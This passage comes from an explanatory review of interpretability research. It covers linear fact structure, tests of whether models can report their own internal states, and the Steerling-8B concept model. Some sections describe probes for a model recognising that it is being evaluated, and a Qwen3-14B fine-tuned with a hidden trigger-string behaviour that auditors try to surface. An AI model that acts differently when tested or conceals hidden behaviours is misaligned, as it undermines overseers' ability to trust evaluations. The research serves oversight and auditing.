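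They counted how often the subject and object of a factual relation appeared in the same stretch of training text, searching about 2 trillion tokens for the OLMo models. This is only a proxy for naming, because a text can mention France and Paris without stating that Paris is the capital. The researchers then calculated LREs at eight points during OLMo's training.

Average co-occurrence had a correlation of 0.82 with causality, higher than the frequency of the subjects (0.66) or objects (0.59) alone. Merullo and colleagues treated causality above 0.9 as nearly perfect linearity. Relations consistently reached this level once their subjects and objects had occurred together, on average, about this many times:

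| Model | Parameters | Co-occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | 4,000 |

The larger models needed fewer co-occurrences, but three models are too few to establish an effect of size. The thresholds are also averages over whole relations, so a particular fact need not become linear at its thousandth mention. Some relations became linear below the threshold.

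The stage of training made little difference. Relations with enough co-occurrences were already likely to have good LREs after 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the full training. In some cases, linear structure came before accurate naming. For the relation between foods and their countries, causality reached 65% when the model's accuracy was 42%, and further training closed the gap.

However, OLMo-7B named the constellations of stars with 84% accuracy when the prompt included five examples, even though causality was only 44%. These stars and constellations had occurred together about 21 times on average. Frequent co-occurrence thus predicts linear structure well, but a model can learn to name rarer facts without that structure.

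### Estimating what was in the training text

If frequent terms tend to have better linear structure, then that structure should help predict how frequent a term was. Merullo and colleagues tested this with a random forest, a prediction method that averages many decision trees. They used it to estimate how often a term appeared in the training text from the LRE scores, the language model's accuracy and the probability that the model gave the correct answer. They tested it on relations it had not been fitted to.

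For objects, about 70% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. The average error corresponded to a factor of about 8, compared with about 67 without LRE scores. The method also transferred between models. When it was fitted on OLMo and tested on GPT-J, its estimates were within a factor of ten for 65% of objects, compared with 42% without LRE scores and 31% for guessing the average frequency.

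Individual estimates could still be very poor. "Princess Diana" appeared 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text. The method estimated 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's. Its estimates of how often a subject and object appeared together were also barely better than guessing the average, even though this frequency had the strongest correlation with linearity.

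Merullo and colleagues don't claim that frequency causes linear structure, because testing this would require pretraining models again on altered text. Rohweder and colleagues later found a weaker correlation of 0.46 between co-occurrence and faithfulness across 28 relations in a newer model, OLMo 3 7B. They used a different measure of linearity and compared ranks instead of raw values, so the two correlations aren't directly comparable.

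Rohweder and colleagues could predict faithfulness better from the words the model already tended to produce about a subject. They inserted a subject into the prompt "{} is known for" and estimated which words the subject's hidden state made more likely. Relations whose answers ranked higher among these words tended to have more faithful LREs, with a correlation of 0.74 in this model and between 0.43 and 0.69 in six others. A capital may be linearly readable because it is one of the most prominent things a model associates with a country, whereas a father's name is usually a less prominent association with a person.

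### Frequency is not the same as variety

A pair of words that appears thousands of times on the web usually appears in many different sentences. Merullo and colleagues counted how often pairs appeared but didn't measure how much the wording varied. They speculate that the way facts are presented has little effect on linear structure.

The biography experiments give a reason to doubt this. When the model was trained on one fixed biography per person, employers could not be decoded from names even after hundreds of repetitions. This doesn't directly contradict the thresholds, because the biography model was much smaller and its text was artificial.

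Experiments on retrieving facts also separate the two factors, although they don't measure linear structure. When Jang and colleagues trained their statement-only model four times as long, its accuracy on list prompts stayed at zero. Accuracy rose to 38% when other request forms made up 5% of the training, but only to 0.3% when reworded statements made up the same share.

In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models trained repeatedly on the same statement often gave answers that were only approximately right. Their accuracy was 26 to 28 points lower under strict marking than under lenient marking. Training on restatements, questions and implications of the same fact reduced the gap to 3 or 4 points.

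Varied wording helps some models more than others. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports that repeating the original text helped up to about 20 exposures, after which performance fell sharply. With paraphrases, models with at least 7 billion parameters kept improving up to about 40 exposures, but paraphrasing slightly harmed a 1-billion-parameter model. The benefit also depended on how many examples the model processed in each training step.

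Researchers could separate frequency from variety by training models on the same number of co-occurrences but with different amounts of rewording, and comparing their LREs. Merullo and colleagues' search tool records where each term appears, so it could also help measure variety in existing training text.

### Adding a naming task late in training

The two studies suggest that training a model late on to name a property generalises to new cases mainly when earlier training has already organised those cases suitably. If a model has often read about places together with their continents, the continents are likely to be linearly readable, and a few labelled places may be enough to teach it new names for all the continents. Without that structure, the same training can leave the model answering perfectly about the labelled cases but poorly about others.

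The step from frequent co-occurrence to successful late naming is plausible, but neither study tested this whole sequence. Merullo and colleagues didn't teach their models new names, and Mehri and Schütze controlled for how often subjects appeared, but not for how often subjects and answers appeared together. The two studies also measured linearity differently.

Before fine-tuning, a developer can check for this structure by fitting a linear probe to the pretrained model's activations on some of the labelled cases and testing it on the rest. If the probe scores poorly, the fine-tuned model may not apply the names correctly to new cases, even if the pretrained model can already state the underlying facts. The developer could then add varied examples earlier in training, since more passes over the same labels would mainly improve memorisation.

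Late training can more easily fix a different problem, in which the model has stored a fact but doesn't retrieve it for a particular kind of request. While training a model on new statements, Jang and colleagues moved the hidden state at the answer position towards the state that another request form would produce. When they tested the model without this change, it completed "The capital of X:" correctly 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% after ordinary training on the same statements.

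## Altered activations and test situations: what a model can report about itself

People who oversee a language model may want to know whether it has recognised that it is being tested, or whether it picked up a hidden behaviour during training. They can fit a probe to its hidden states or ask it, and the two methods often give different answers.

### Which sentence did the researchers alter?

Comparing the methods requires a property of the model's state whose true value is known. Researchers can create one by altering the state themselves. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave the language model OLMo 3 32B a prompt with nine numbered sentences. As the model processed the prompt, they added the same vector to the hidden state at every word of one sentence:

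new hidden state = old hidden state + α × r × v

Here v is a direction of length 1, r is the typical length of a hidden state at that layer, and α is the strength. In the main experiment α was 4, so the added vector was four times as long as a typical hidden state. Half the trials used the direction for a concept such as "volcanoes", and the other half used a random direction. The prompt's wording stayed the same.

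The researchers then asked the model which sentence they had altered. They took the highest-scoring digit from 1 to 9 as its answer, and fitted a linear probe to the hidden state at the same position, at layer 24 of 64. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, which is chance. For the released base model, trained on trillions of tokens, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%.

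Ordinary text doesn't teach a model to say which sentence someone has altered, so naming training can't explain the early linear signal. Even before any training, the probe was 37.2% accurate, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels. Attention carries information to later positions even when its weights are random. In other randomly initialised networks, which received no question, a probe identified the altered sentence 31.5% of the time just after the list and 21.5% of the time 256 tokens later. Blocking attention from the altered sentence removed the signal completely.

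The results also depend heavily on where the researchers add the vector. For the main figures, they added it after layer 0, the first layer. When they added it at layer 6 of the released model, the model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%, and the probe's fell from 99.1% to 83.1%. A test at layer 6 alone would have suggested that the model usually can't locate an alteration. Rubin and colleagues don't explain the difference, but they note that vectors of the same relative size can disrupt a network to different degrees. They chose the main setting after trying many, partly because the released model answered best there.

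The comparison also favours the probe, which learned from 288 labelled trials, while the model had no examples. Neither score shows that the model's answers rely on the directions the probe uses.

### Is this a test?

Developers routinely test models, whereas nobody adds large vectors to a model's hidden states in ordinary use. If a model recognises a test and behaves better because of it, the results are a poor guide to how it will behave elsewhere. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for a linear signal of this recognition in six models.

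Heidari and colleagues reused 16 pairs of prompts from a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues. The two prompts in each pair differed only in whether they described a real user or an evaluation. At each layer, Heidari and colleagues averaged the differences between the paired prompts' hidden states to get a direction. They then used these directions to separate real user conversations from prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark. The AUROC, which is 0.5 at chance, was above 0.7 at the best layer in every model, but below 0.5 at several other layers, especially in the Olmo models.

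For Olmo 3, the researchers could compare stages of training. The test signal was already present in the base models. It became clearer after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses, and then changed little. The table shows how often another language model, acting as a judge, found at least weak signs in a response that the model had recognised a test:

| Stage | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
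|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Preference training | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

Heidari and colleagues don't report whether the fine-tuning data contained examples that call a prompt a test, so we can't conclude that teaching the models to name tests strengthened the linear signal. Fine-tuning also teaches a model the chat format and how to begin a reply. Because the probe reads the hidden state just before the reply, this training could make many properties of a prompt easier to decode there. Training a second model on the same data with every mention of tests removed would help separate these explanations.

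Across individual prompts, the rank correlation between the signal and the mentions also never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models random directions did at least as well. This is partly because mentions were so rare that they varied little between prompts. However, pushing the hidden states towards the test side of the direction did increase mentions. On the judge's scale from 0 to 3, the average score rose by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, but by only about 0.2 in the 32B Olmo reasoning model. The direction can therefore affect what a model says about being tested.

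The direction may also partly reflect style. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that MASK prompts differ from user conversations in topic, style and length, but argue that style is unlikely to be the main factor because the 16 pairs were matched for it. Matching makes this less likely, but the direction can still overlap with a direction for style, and the benchmark comparison can't detect that overlap. A stricter test would place the same requests in both settings.

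### What does a request need?

A model that uses tools has to work out what a request requires before choosing one. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) classified requests by three yes-or-no questions:

- Does the request need outside information, such as today's news?
- Does it need processing, such as arithmetic or a comparison?
- Does it ask for something to be changed, such as a booking?

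They fitted linear probes to the hidden state at the end of each request, before asking the model for any labels. Separately, they gave the model the definitions and four worked examples, and asked it to answer the three questions itself. The table shows how often all three answers were right:

| Model | Linear probes | Model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 59.7% |
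| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8% | 69.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 92.5% | 54.4% |

Classifiers that saw only the text reached 83% to 86%, so much of the probes' success could come from wording. The probes' advantage grew when the wording was misleading. On those requests, they were right 58% to 62% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for the text classifiers. In one example, the user tells the model that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, then asks how many it lists. The title suggests that the model should check the current inventory, but the answer is in the request.

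Choo and colleagues describe the models as "structured but silent", but the probes were trained on 1,600 labelled requests, while the models were given only four examples. Some of the definitions are also hard to guess. For example, "find a hotel" never counts as a request for a change, even if the person plans to book. Part of the gap in accuracy between the probes and the models' own labels may therefore reflect how well the models had learned the researchers' categories. Llama's own labels were nearly as accurate as the probe's for changes (98.0% against 99.2%) but much less accurate for outside information (78.8% against 97.3%).

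A fairer comparison would use the same 1,600 requests to fine-tune the models to name the categories. The experiments that renamed continents after animals suggest this would work well, because the categories are already linearly decodable.

### Training models to report alterations

Several researchers have trained models to report on their own states. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) showed that yes-or-no questions are a poor test of this in small models. Adding a vector to Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states made the model more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether it had detected an injected thought. But the vector increased "yes" answers just as much when the model was asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

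Hahami and colleagues therefore trained models to pick the altered sentence from a list of ten. In Llama-3.2-1B, average accuracy across layers and strengths rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%. Training on random vectors instead of concept vectors raised it to only 14.9%. They also report that the skill transferred to a new task, choosing which of two sentences was altered more strongly. Average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, but chance was 50%, so this is weak evidence of transfer. They don't report probes from before and after training, so the model may have learned to use a trace that was already linearly decodable.

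Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, compared hidden states before and after training. They fine-tuned seven models to report whether someone had added a concept vector to their hidden states and, if so, to name the concept. On concepts left out of training, the best model detected 95.5% of the alterations, up from 7.9% before training, and named 71.2% of the concepts. It never reported an alteration when there was none.

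In one of the models, Gemma 2 9B, the researchers followed the effect of each added vector from layer 28, where they added it, to layer 41, the last. The effects of different concepts' vectors started in different directions but turned towards a shared one, and their cosine with it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.75. A single linear map plus a constant could predict a vector's effect on the last layer. When the researchers added this predicted effect directly to the last layer, the model reported an alteration with a probability of 0.503, almost the same as the 0.502 for an ordinary alteration. Adding the original vector there gave only 0.326. The model's output depends on the shared direction, so that direction is linearly represented.

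However, a linear map predicted the effects almost as well before fine-tuning (cosine 0.79) as after it (0.83). The effects predicted for the original model didn't trigger reports in the fine-tuned one. Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that fine-tuning redirected an existing linear process towards a direction that the output could use. Training the model to name the signal therefore doesn't seem to have made it linear.

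The trained detector also responded well only to vectors that pointed in similar directions to those in its training. It detected at most 9% of vectors from methods whose directions had a cosine below 0.3 with the training vectors. The training lowered Gemma's score on a set of school arithmetic problems from 82.8% to 13.0% and raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen 2.5 32B complied with from 1% to 23%, without any vector added.

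*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a similar limit. A direction for pain was easy to decode where the tested models formed their reports, and it changed what they wrote, but the models didn't report it. A small add-on learned to report the state without error, but generalised little beyond the directions it was trained on.

In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) instead trained models to report ordinary events inside them. Some large models send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, and Geiping trained models to say which expert had ranked highest for a given word. One aim was to find out whether this training makes a model's internals easier to read, but Geiping concludes only that it did not make them harder to read with probes.

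### Reporting a hidden behaviour

A hidden behaviour is harder to report than an added vector, because it may appear only under rare conditions. For one experiment in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-14B to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a particular string. A model like this tends to give a stock description of a helpful assistant when asked whether it does anything unusual.

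Their method, SAR, trains a small add-on while the model itself stays frozen. It first finds a direction for the behaviour by running two sets of prompts through the model, one from the data that taught the behaviour and one of ordinary requests. The direction v is the difference between their average hidden states just before the reply. The add-on then learns from 37 general questions about the model's behaviour, none of which mentions French:

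total loss = token loss + alignment loss + 10 × coherence loss

The token loss rewards ordinary answers to the general questions. The alignment loss acts on the hidden states h while the model writes its answer. At each of eight layers, it is

max(0, 0.2 − cosine of h and v)

A cosine of 0.05 gives a loss of 0.15, and a cosine of 0.2 or more gives no loss. The coherence loss works the same way, but uses a direction that separates describing a behaviour in English from performing it.

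SAR makes the behaviour's direction active in the hidden states and relies on the model to put it into words. This reverses the usual order of naming training, which rewards the correct name and leaves the hidden states to adjust.

Kutsyk and Zieliński tested each part of the method on the French behaviour, using 500 responses per version:

| Version | Correct reports in English | Responses in French |
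|---|---|---|
| Full method | 16.6% | 7 |
| No alignment loss | 4.8% | 1 |
| No coherence loss | 5.2% | 0 |
| No token loss | 0% | 498 |
| Random direction in place of v | 0% | 0 |

The result for the random direction is good evidence that the reports depend on what v represents. The drops to about 5% are less conclusive, because small changes in the settings had equally large effects. Lowering the target cosine from 0.2 to 0.15 reduced correct reports to 1.8%, and raising it to 0.3 increased them to 35.2%. These tests also covered only one behaviour.

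Since v comes partly from the training data, the add-on might describe the data rather than the model. To check this, Kutsyk and Zieliński applied SAR to the model at five points in its fine-tuning on the French data. When the model had barely learned to switch languages, at most 8% of the questions got at least one correct report in five attempts. Once it had largely learned the behaviour, more than half did. The data were the same throughout, so the reports depended on what the model had learned.

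Across seven behaviours and one control model, SAR gave at least one correct report in five attempts on an average of 66% of questions. An earlier method, described in *Introspection Adapters* (2026), trains one add-on on many models with known behaviours and averaged 39% on the same test. But 29% of SAR's responses described a behaviour the model didn't have, compared with 59% for the earlier method. An auditor who doesn't already know the answer would have to tell the false reports from the true ones.

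### Could the models be reading the text instead?

A model can report its state correctly by working out the answer from the text. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined an experiment in which language models learned, from examples in a prompt, to predict labels computed from their own hidden states. The texts described people's actions, and one set of labels came from a probe for whether the action was wrong, so the models could succeed by judging the action. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the right-and-wrong labels used to fit the probe, so that its direction no longer tracked right and wrong, the models did little better than always guessing the more common label. For another set of labels, classifiers that saw only the input words matched or beat the models.

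The same problem affects methods that use a second language model to describe a model's hidden states. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested one such method on factual questions. The method averaged 64% when given Llama 3's hidden states, and an ordinary copy of Llama 3 given only the text also averaged 64%.

One reply is to keep the text fixed and change only the hidden states, as Rubin and colleagues did, so that the visible text can't explain a model's success. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses the same kind of design and counts a report as introspective only if changing the internal property would change the report.

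Singh and colleagues accept this but argue that the model may only be detecting that something is unusual. They added trials in which a strange prompt, with no added vector, pushed the model towards a concept. Four models often reported these prompts as alterations to their hidden states, even when instructed to distinguish the two. Locating an altered sentence requires more than detecting that something is unusual. But even a random network contains some information about the location, so success at this task doesn't show that a model can inspect its own computation more generally.

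A model's report can also depend on a hidden state other than the one it was asked about. In *Don't Ask* (2026), steering models along directions for emotions changed their ratings of their own states as expected. But the rating for one emotion often matched the probe for a different emotion better than the probe for the emotion being rated. The ratings also mostly reflected the hidden state after the question, which the question had changed.

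Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, with a linear head on its last layer, to report the exact activation of a chosen neuron at a chosen word. After ordinary training on correct values, the reports closely matched the neuron's activation on new text. But when the researchers changed the activation themselves, reports on neurons in late layers didn't reflect the change unless the word was at the very end of the text.

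Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass. Suppose a neuron is active on French text. A model can learn to report a high value for it whenever the model reads French, without using the neuron. The value is then linearly decodable from the last layer and the reports are accurate, but they would not change if the neuron itself were altered.

To prevent this, Tang and colleagues also replaced the neuron's value with random ones during training and rewarded the model for reporting those:

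total loss = w × loss on natural values + (1 − w) × loss on replaced values + β × change in ordinary predictions

The weight w balances the two kinds of report, and the last term discourages changes to the model's normal behaviour. After this training, the model's reports tracked replaced values much better. They were also more accurate on natural values, especially in text unlike the training data, such as Bengali. The skill generalised to other positions in a text but not to neurons or layers left out of the training, so an overseer would have to train the model on every signal it should report.

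## Steerling-8B: a language model pretrained on 33,000 named concepts

Steerling-8B is a language model with 8 billion parameters, built by the company Guide Labs. Guide Labs labelled the pretraining text with 33,732 concepts and trained the model on those labels from the start, whereas teaching a model to report its internal signals one at a time would leave most of them unnamed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which is the largest attempt so far to build named concepts into a language model. Apart from an independent clinical test, the main evidence about it comes from Guide Labs.

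### From documents to concept labels

The researchers found no existing list of concepts broad enough to cover web pages, scientific papers, mathematics and code, so they built one with a system called Atlas. They sampled 6.6 million documents and split them into 44 million passages of whole sentences, each about 150 tokens long (256 for mathematics and code). They then used the language model Mistral Small to give each passage 10 to 15 short tags for features such as its topic, purpose and tone. This produced 14 million different tags, many with nearly the same meaning, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog".

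An algorithm sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning. The researchers discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had Mistral Small name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. This left about 33,600 concepts. They added about 126 labels for tone, references to demographic groups and alignment-related content, then trained a small classifier to assign the concepts and ran it on all 11 billion passages of the pretraining text.

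The classifier's labels are noisier than the original tags. Mistral Small rated how clearly each label applied to its passage, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central). The original tags averaged 3.62, while the classifier's labels averaged 2.94, just below "moderately present". People who rated some of the same samples scored them about 0.4 points higher than Mistral Small did.

The researchers also tested whether the concept names made sense to people. For 34 concepts, annotators saw a list of typical words and rated possible names without knowing where the names came from. Mistral Small's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 or less for names of similar but different concepts. But when annotators had to name 100 concepts from such lists themselves, they judged the words to form a recognisable concept in only 55% of their responses.

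### A label for a passage, not for a word

The classifier labels whole passages, so a label shows only that a concept occurs somewhere in the passage. Steerling's training has to connect these labels to the hidden states of individual tokens.

Steerling is a masked diffusion model. Instead of always predicting the next token, it learns to fill in tokens that the training procedure has masked at random. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens, and each position can use information from its whole block and from earlier blocks. At every masked token, the model computes an activation between 0 and 1 for each concept. The training procedure combines these into one probability for the passage:

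P(concept in passage) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the concept's activations at the n masked tokens. For example, activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. One activation close to 1, at any of the tokens, is enough to bring the probability close to 1. But 100 activations of 0.01 also give a probability of 0.63, so a model can detect a concept in a passage without locating it at any particular token.

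A missing label is ambiguous too, because the classifier may have overlooked the concept. The researchers allowed for this when they trained the classifier, but Steerling's concept loss counts every unlabelled concept as absent.

### How the concept module splits a score

The concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the output layer. It divides the last hidden state h into three parts:

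h = known part + unknown part + remainder

The module forms the known part by multiplying each concept's activation by a learned direction for that concept and adding up the results. The unknown part works the same way but uses 101,196 features learned without labels. The remainder is h minus these two parts.

Suppose h has only two entries, (2, 1.5), and the output weights for the word "court" are (1, 2). With two known concepts and one unknown feature, the split might look like this:

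| Part | Activation | Direction | Share of h | Share of the score for "court" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known: contract law | 0.9 | (1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9) | 2.7 |
| Known: baking | 0.1 | (1, −1) | (0.1, −0.1) | −0.1 |
| Unknown feature | 0.5 | (1.2, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.4) | 1.4 |
| Remainder | | | (0.4, 0.3) | 1.0 |
| Total | | | (2, 1.5) | 5.0 |

The known concepts contribute 2.6 to the score, the unknown feature 1.4 and the remainder 1.0.

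### Four losses

The training objective adds four losses with equal weights:

- The language modelling loss rewards the model for filling in the masked tokens correctly.
- The concept loss rewards passage probabilities that match the labels.
- The reconstruction loss trains the unknown features to reproduce what is left of h after subtracting the directions of the labelled concepts. This keeps the remainder small.
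- The independence loss penalises covariance between the known and unknown parts, so that the unknown features don't duplicate the named concepts.

During pretraining, the reconstruction and independence losses adjust only the unknown features. The transformer itself learns from the other two losses and, strictly speaking, only the concept loss trains it to name concepts.

To limit leakage, the researchers also replaced the predicted activations with the true labels before the output layer, at first always and later half of the time. In a smaller model, this also proved important for giving the directions their meaning. When the researchers phased out the true labels completely during pretraining, the smaller model's language performance didn't suffer, but the match between concept directions and names fell from about 3.7 to 2.6 on a five-point scale. This is probably because true labels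 add the "contract law" direction only in passages about contract law, so the language modelling loss pushes it towards the words common in those passages.

### What is linear by construction

The scores in the table add up exactly for any activations and directions, even if the model has learned nothing about contract law, because the output layer is linear and the remainder makes up any difference. Training still has to make the activations match the labels, point the directions towards related words and move useful information out of the remainder.

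The remainder also makes the three parts always add up to the original h, so in normal use the output layer receives the same hidden state as it would without the module. If someone replaced the activations with random numbers, the remainder would change to compensate, and the model would write the same text. In the X-ray models of Koh and colleagues, by contrast, the image could affect the grade only through the concept values. Editing a concept in Steerling's module changes the output only if the remainder keeps its old value.

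Madsen and colleagues define an "inherently interpretable" model partly by two conditions. The named variables must be part of the computation that produces the output, and a concept's stated contribution must predict the effect of editing it. They argue that an additive bottleneck meets both. It meets the second when the edit is inside the module and the remainder is held fixed. It is doubtful whether a finished model meets the first if its output would be the same with different activations. During training, the researchers randomly dropped parts of the remainder, at a rate of 10% and later 30%, to discourage the model from relying on it.

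A concept in Steerling also has two sets of weights, one for detecting it and one for its direction in the known part. The paper describes the detector as a small network, but its compute estimate counts only a single matrix. If the estimate is right, the detector amounts to 33,732 linear probes trained together with the model. The pretraining losses don't require the two directions for a concept to match, so it can be linearly decodable along one direction while the module adds it along another.

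### How well the model learned the concepts

Steerling went through pretraining on 1.2 trillion tokens, a further stage called mid-training on 150 billion tokens, and then fine-tuning to follow instructions. The researchers tracked four measures:

| Measure | Pretrained | Mid-trained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
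| Share of scores outside the remainder | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match between directions and names (1–5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

A concept loss as low as 0.002 is weak evidence that the model predicts concepts well, because nearly all the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. The classifier assigned about eight concepts per passage in its held-out test. At that rate, a predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8/33,732, would have a loss of about 0.0022.

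The release announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives a more informative figure, an AUROC of 0.962 for detecting known concepts in held-out text. This is good evidence that the model learned to predict the labels, but the announcement doesn't state whether the figure is an average over separate concepts. If all the concepts were pooled into one ranking, a predictor could score well above chance just by ranking common concepts above rare ones. The labels also came from the classifier, so the figure measures agreement with the classifier and not with human readers.

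The independence loss fell during mid-training and then rose by 85% during instruction tuning, so the known and unknown parts became more entangled. Even a loss of zero would rule out only linear relationships between them. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, the covariance between x and x² is zero, although x determines x².

The third measure combines the known and unknown parts:

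share = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |remainder|)

In the example above, the combined share is 4.0/5.0, or 80%, but the named concepts account for only 52%. The paper reports only the combined share for Steerling. In a smaller model, a larger set of weights for the unknown features raised this share from about 80% to 90% without any new named concepts. Because the formula uses absolute values, contributions that cancel each other still count in full. Contributions of 10 from the named concepts, −9 from the unknown features and 1 from the remainder would give a share of 95%, even though half of the final score came from the remainder.

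Removing the remainder is a better test, because the output then really depends on the other two parts. Guide Labs reports that this had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But the unknown features were trained to reproduce whatever the named concepts leave out, so they may account for most of the model's performance. Removing them too would show how much the model can do with the named concepts alone.

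For the fourth measure, the researchers listed the words that each concept's direction favours most and had Mistral Small rate how well they matched the concept's name. The pretraining losses didn't directly reward this match, so a score of 3.73 is encouraging. But Mistral Small had also named the concepts, so an unrelated judge would have been more convincing.

### The missing comparisons

Madsen and colleagues report no probes on the layers below the concept module. The concept loss acts on the last hidden state, so the results don't show how earlier layers represent the concepts.

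They also don't test whether concept labels made the concepts easier to decode than ordinary training would have. They trained smaller networks with and without the concept module, but compared them only on how well they predicted text. A topic such as contract law strongly affects which words come next, so an ordinary model's last hidden state probably contains much of the same information. Fitting the same linear probes to both kinds of network, at several layers, would measure how much the labels helped.

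The closest result comes from an earlier version of the design. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) fitted probes to the concept representations and to the rest of the hidden state. At every model size, the concepts were easier to detect from the concept representations than from the rest. This is evidence that the module helps separate concept information from other information, but it doesn't show that the network as a whole contains more information about the concepts or encodes them more linearly.

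The model's weights are public, so outside researchers can probe the lower layers. Training a matching network without concept labels would be harder, because Guide Labs released the software for running the model but not the training code.

### Scaling and the cost in performance

To measure the cost of the module, Madsen and colleagues trained small networks with and without it, using both next-token prediction and masked diffusion. At each of four computing budgets, they varied the size of the network and found the size with the lowest loss. They then fitted a power law, in which loss is proportional to compute raised to an exponent:

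| Type of network | Exponent without module | Exponent with module |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Masked diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

A more negative exponent means that loss falls faster as compute grows. The researchers think the more negative exponent is largely an artefact of the smallest networks. The module contains about 89% of the parameters in a network with a 10-million-parameter transformer, compared with 4% in Steerling, so it hinders small networks most. They conclude that the module imposes a small penalty that stays the same as networks grow.

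The results support this for small networks. But the compute used to train the networks with the module varied only by a factor of about 30, and Steerling used roughly 250 times as much as the largest of them. The researchers didn't train an 8-billion-parameter network without the module, so the module's effect on performance at that size is extrapolated from the small networks. A curve fitted to the small networks with the module predicted Steerling's loss fairly well (2.61, compared with an actual 2.72).

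All four interpretability measures also improved with compute in the small networks. Increasing network size mainly lowered the concept and independence losses, while longer training mainly improved the match between directions and names. The fitted curves came quite close to Steerling's match score (3.87 predicted, 3.77 actual) and its share outside the remainder (0.915 predicted, 0.876 actual). Its independence loss was 1.55, but a curve based on compute alone predicted 2.16, and one based on network size and training tokens predicted 0.62.

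It is less clear that detection itself improves with scale. Ismail and colleagues found that AUROC in the earlier design stayed flat as models grew. The later claim of improvement is based on the concept loss.

On seven benchmarks, the mid-trained Steerling averaged 51.6%, slightly better than two older models of similar size, LLaMA 2 (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%), but well below LLaMA 3 (60.0%) and LLaDA (61.8%), another diffusion model. All four had used at least twice as much compute as Steerling. After instruction tuning, Steerling fell further behind LLaDA, and scored 33.6% to LLaDA's 54.7% on a different set of six benchmarks.

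These comparisons can't isolate how much the concept module hurts performance, because the models also differ in their data and training. Some of Steerling's weaknesses had other causes. Late in pretraining, the schedule masked so many tokens that the model had little context left, and its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell by about a quarter from its peak. The pretraining text also contained little mathematics or code.

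A strict bottleneck would reduce accuracy more. When the researchers trained a network of about 1.5 billion parameters without a remainder, it scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, compared with 36% with the remainder. The drop is surprising because the earlier design also had no remainder, yet Ismail and colleagues found that it performed almost as well as an ordinary network. A later change to the unknown features may explain the difference. To save memory, the newer design builds all their directions from 256 shared ones, so without the remainder they can't cover all 2,304 dimensions of the smaller network's hidden state.

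### Steering with the concept directions

To steer Steerling towards a concept, the researchers add the concept's direction to the hidden states at masked tokens, starting at a chosen layer and repeating it at every layer above. They tried this with 72 randomly chosen concepts. Mistral Small rated how strongly each text expressed the concept and how well it was written, both from 0 to 2. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either one is low:

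| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

In the pretrained model, steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but the writing was much worse. About a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model never having encountered added directions during training. Another possible explanation is that the model detects concepts with separate weights, so adding a concept's direction needn't increase the activation that the detector computes.

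The researchers addressed both problems during mid-training. In four short phases, they added concept directions to the hidden states and used two new losses. One rewarded the detector for recognising the added concept, and the other rewarded the model for producing words typical of it. These phases used token-level labels because they needed to know where the concept should appear.

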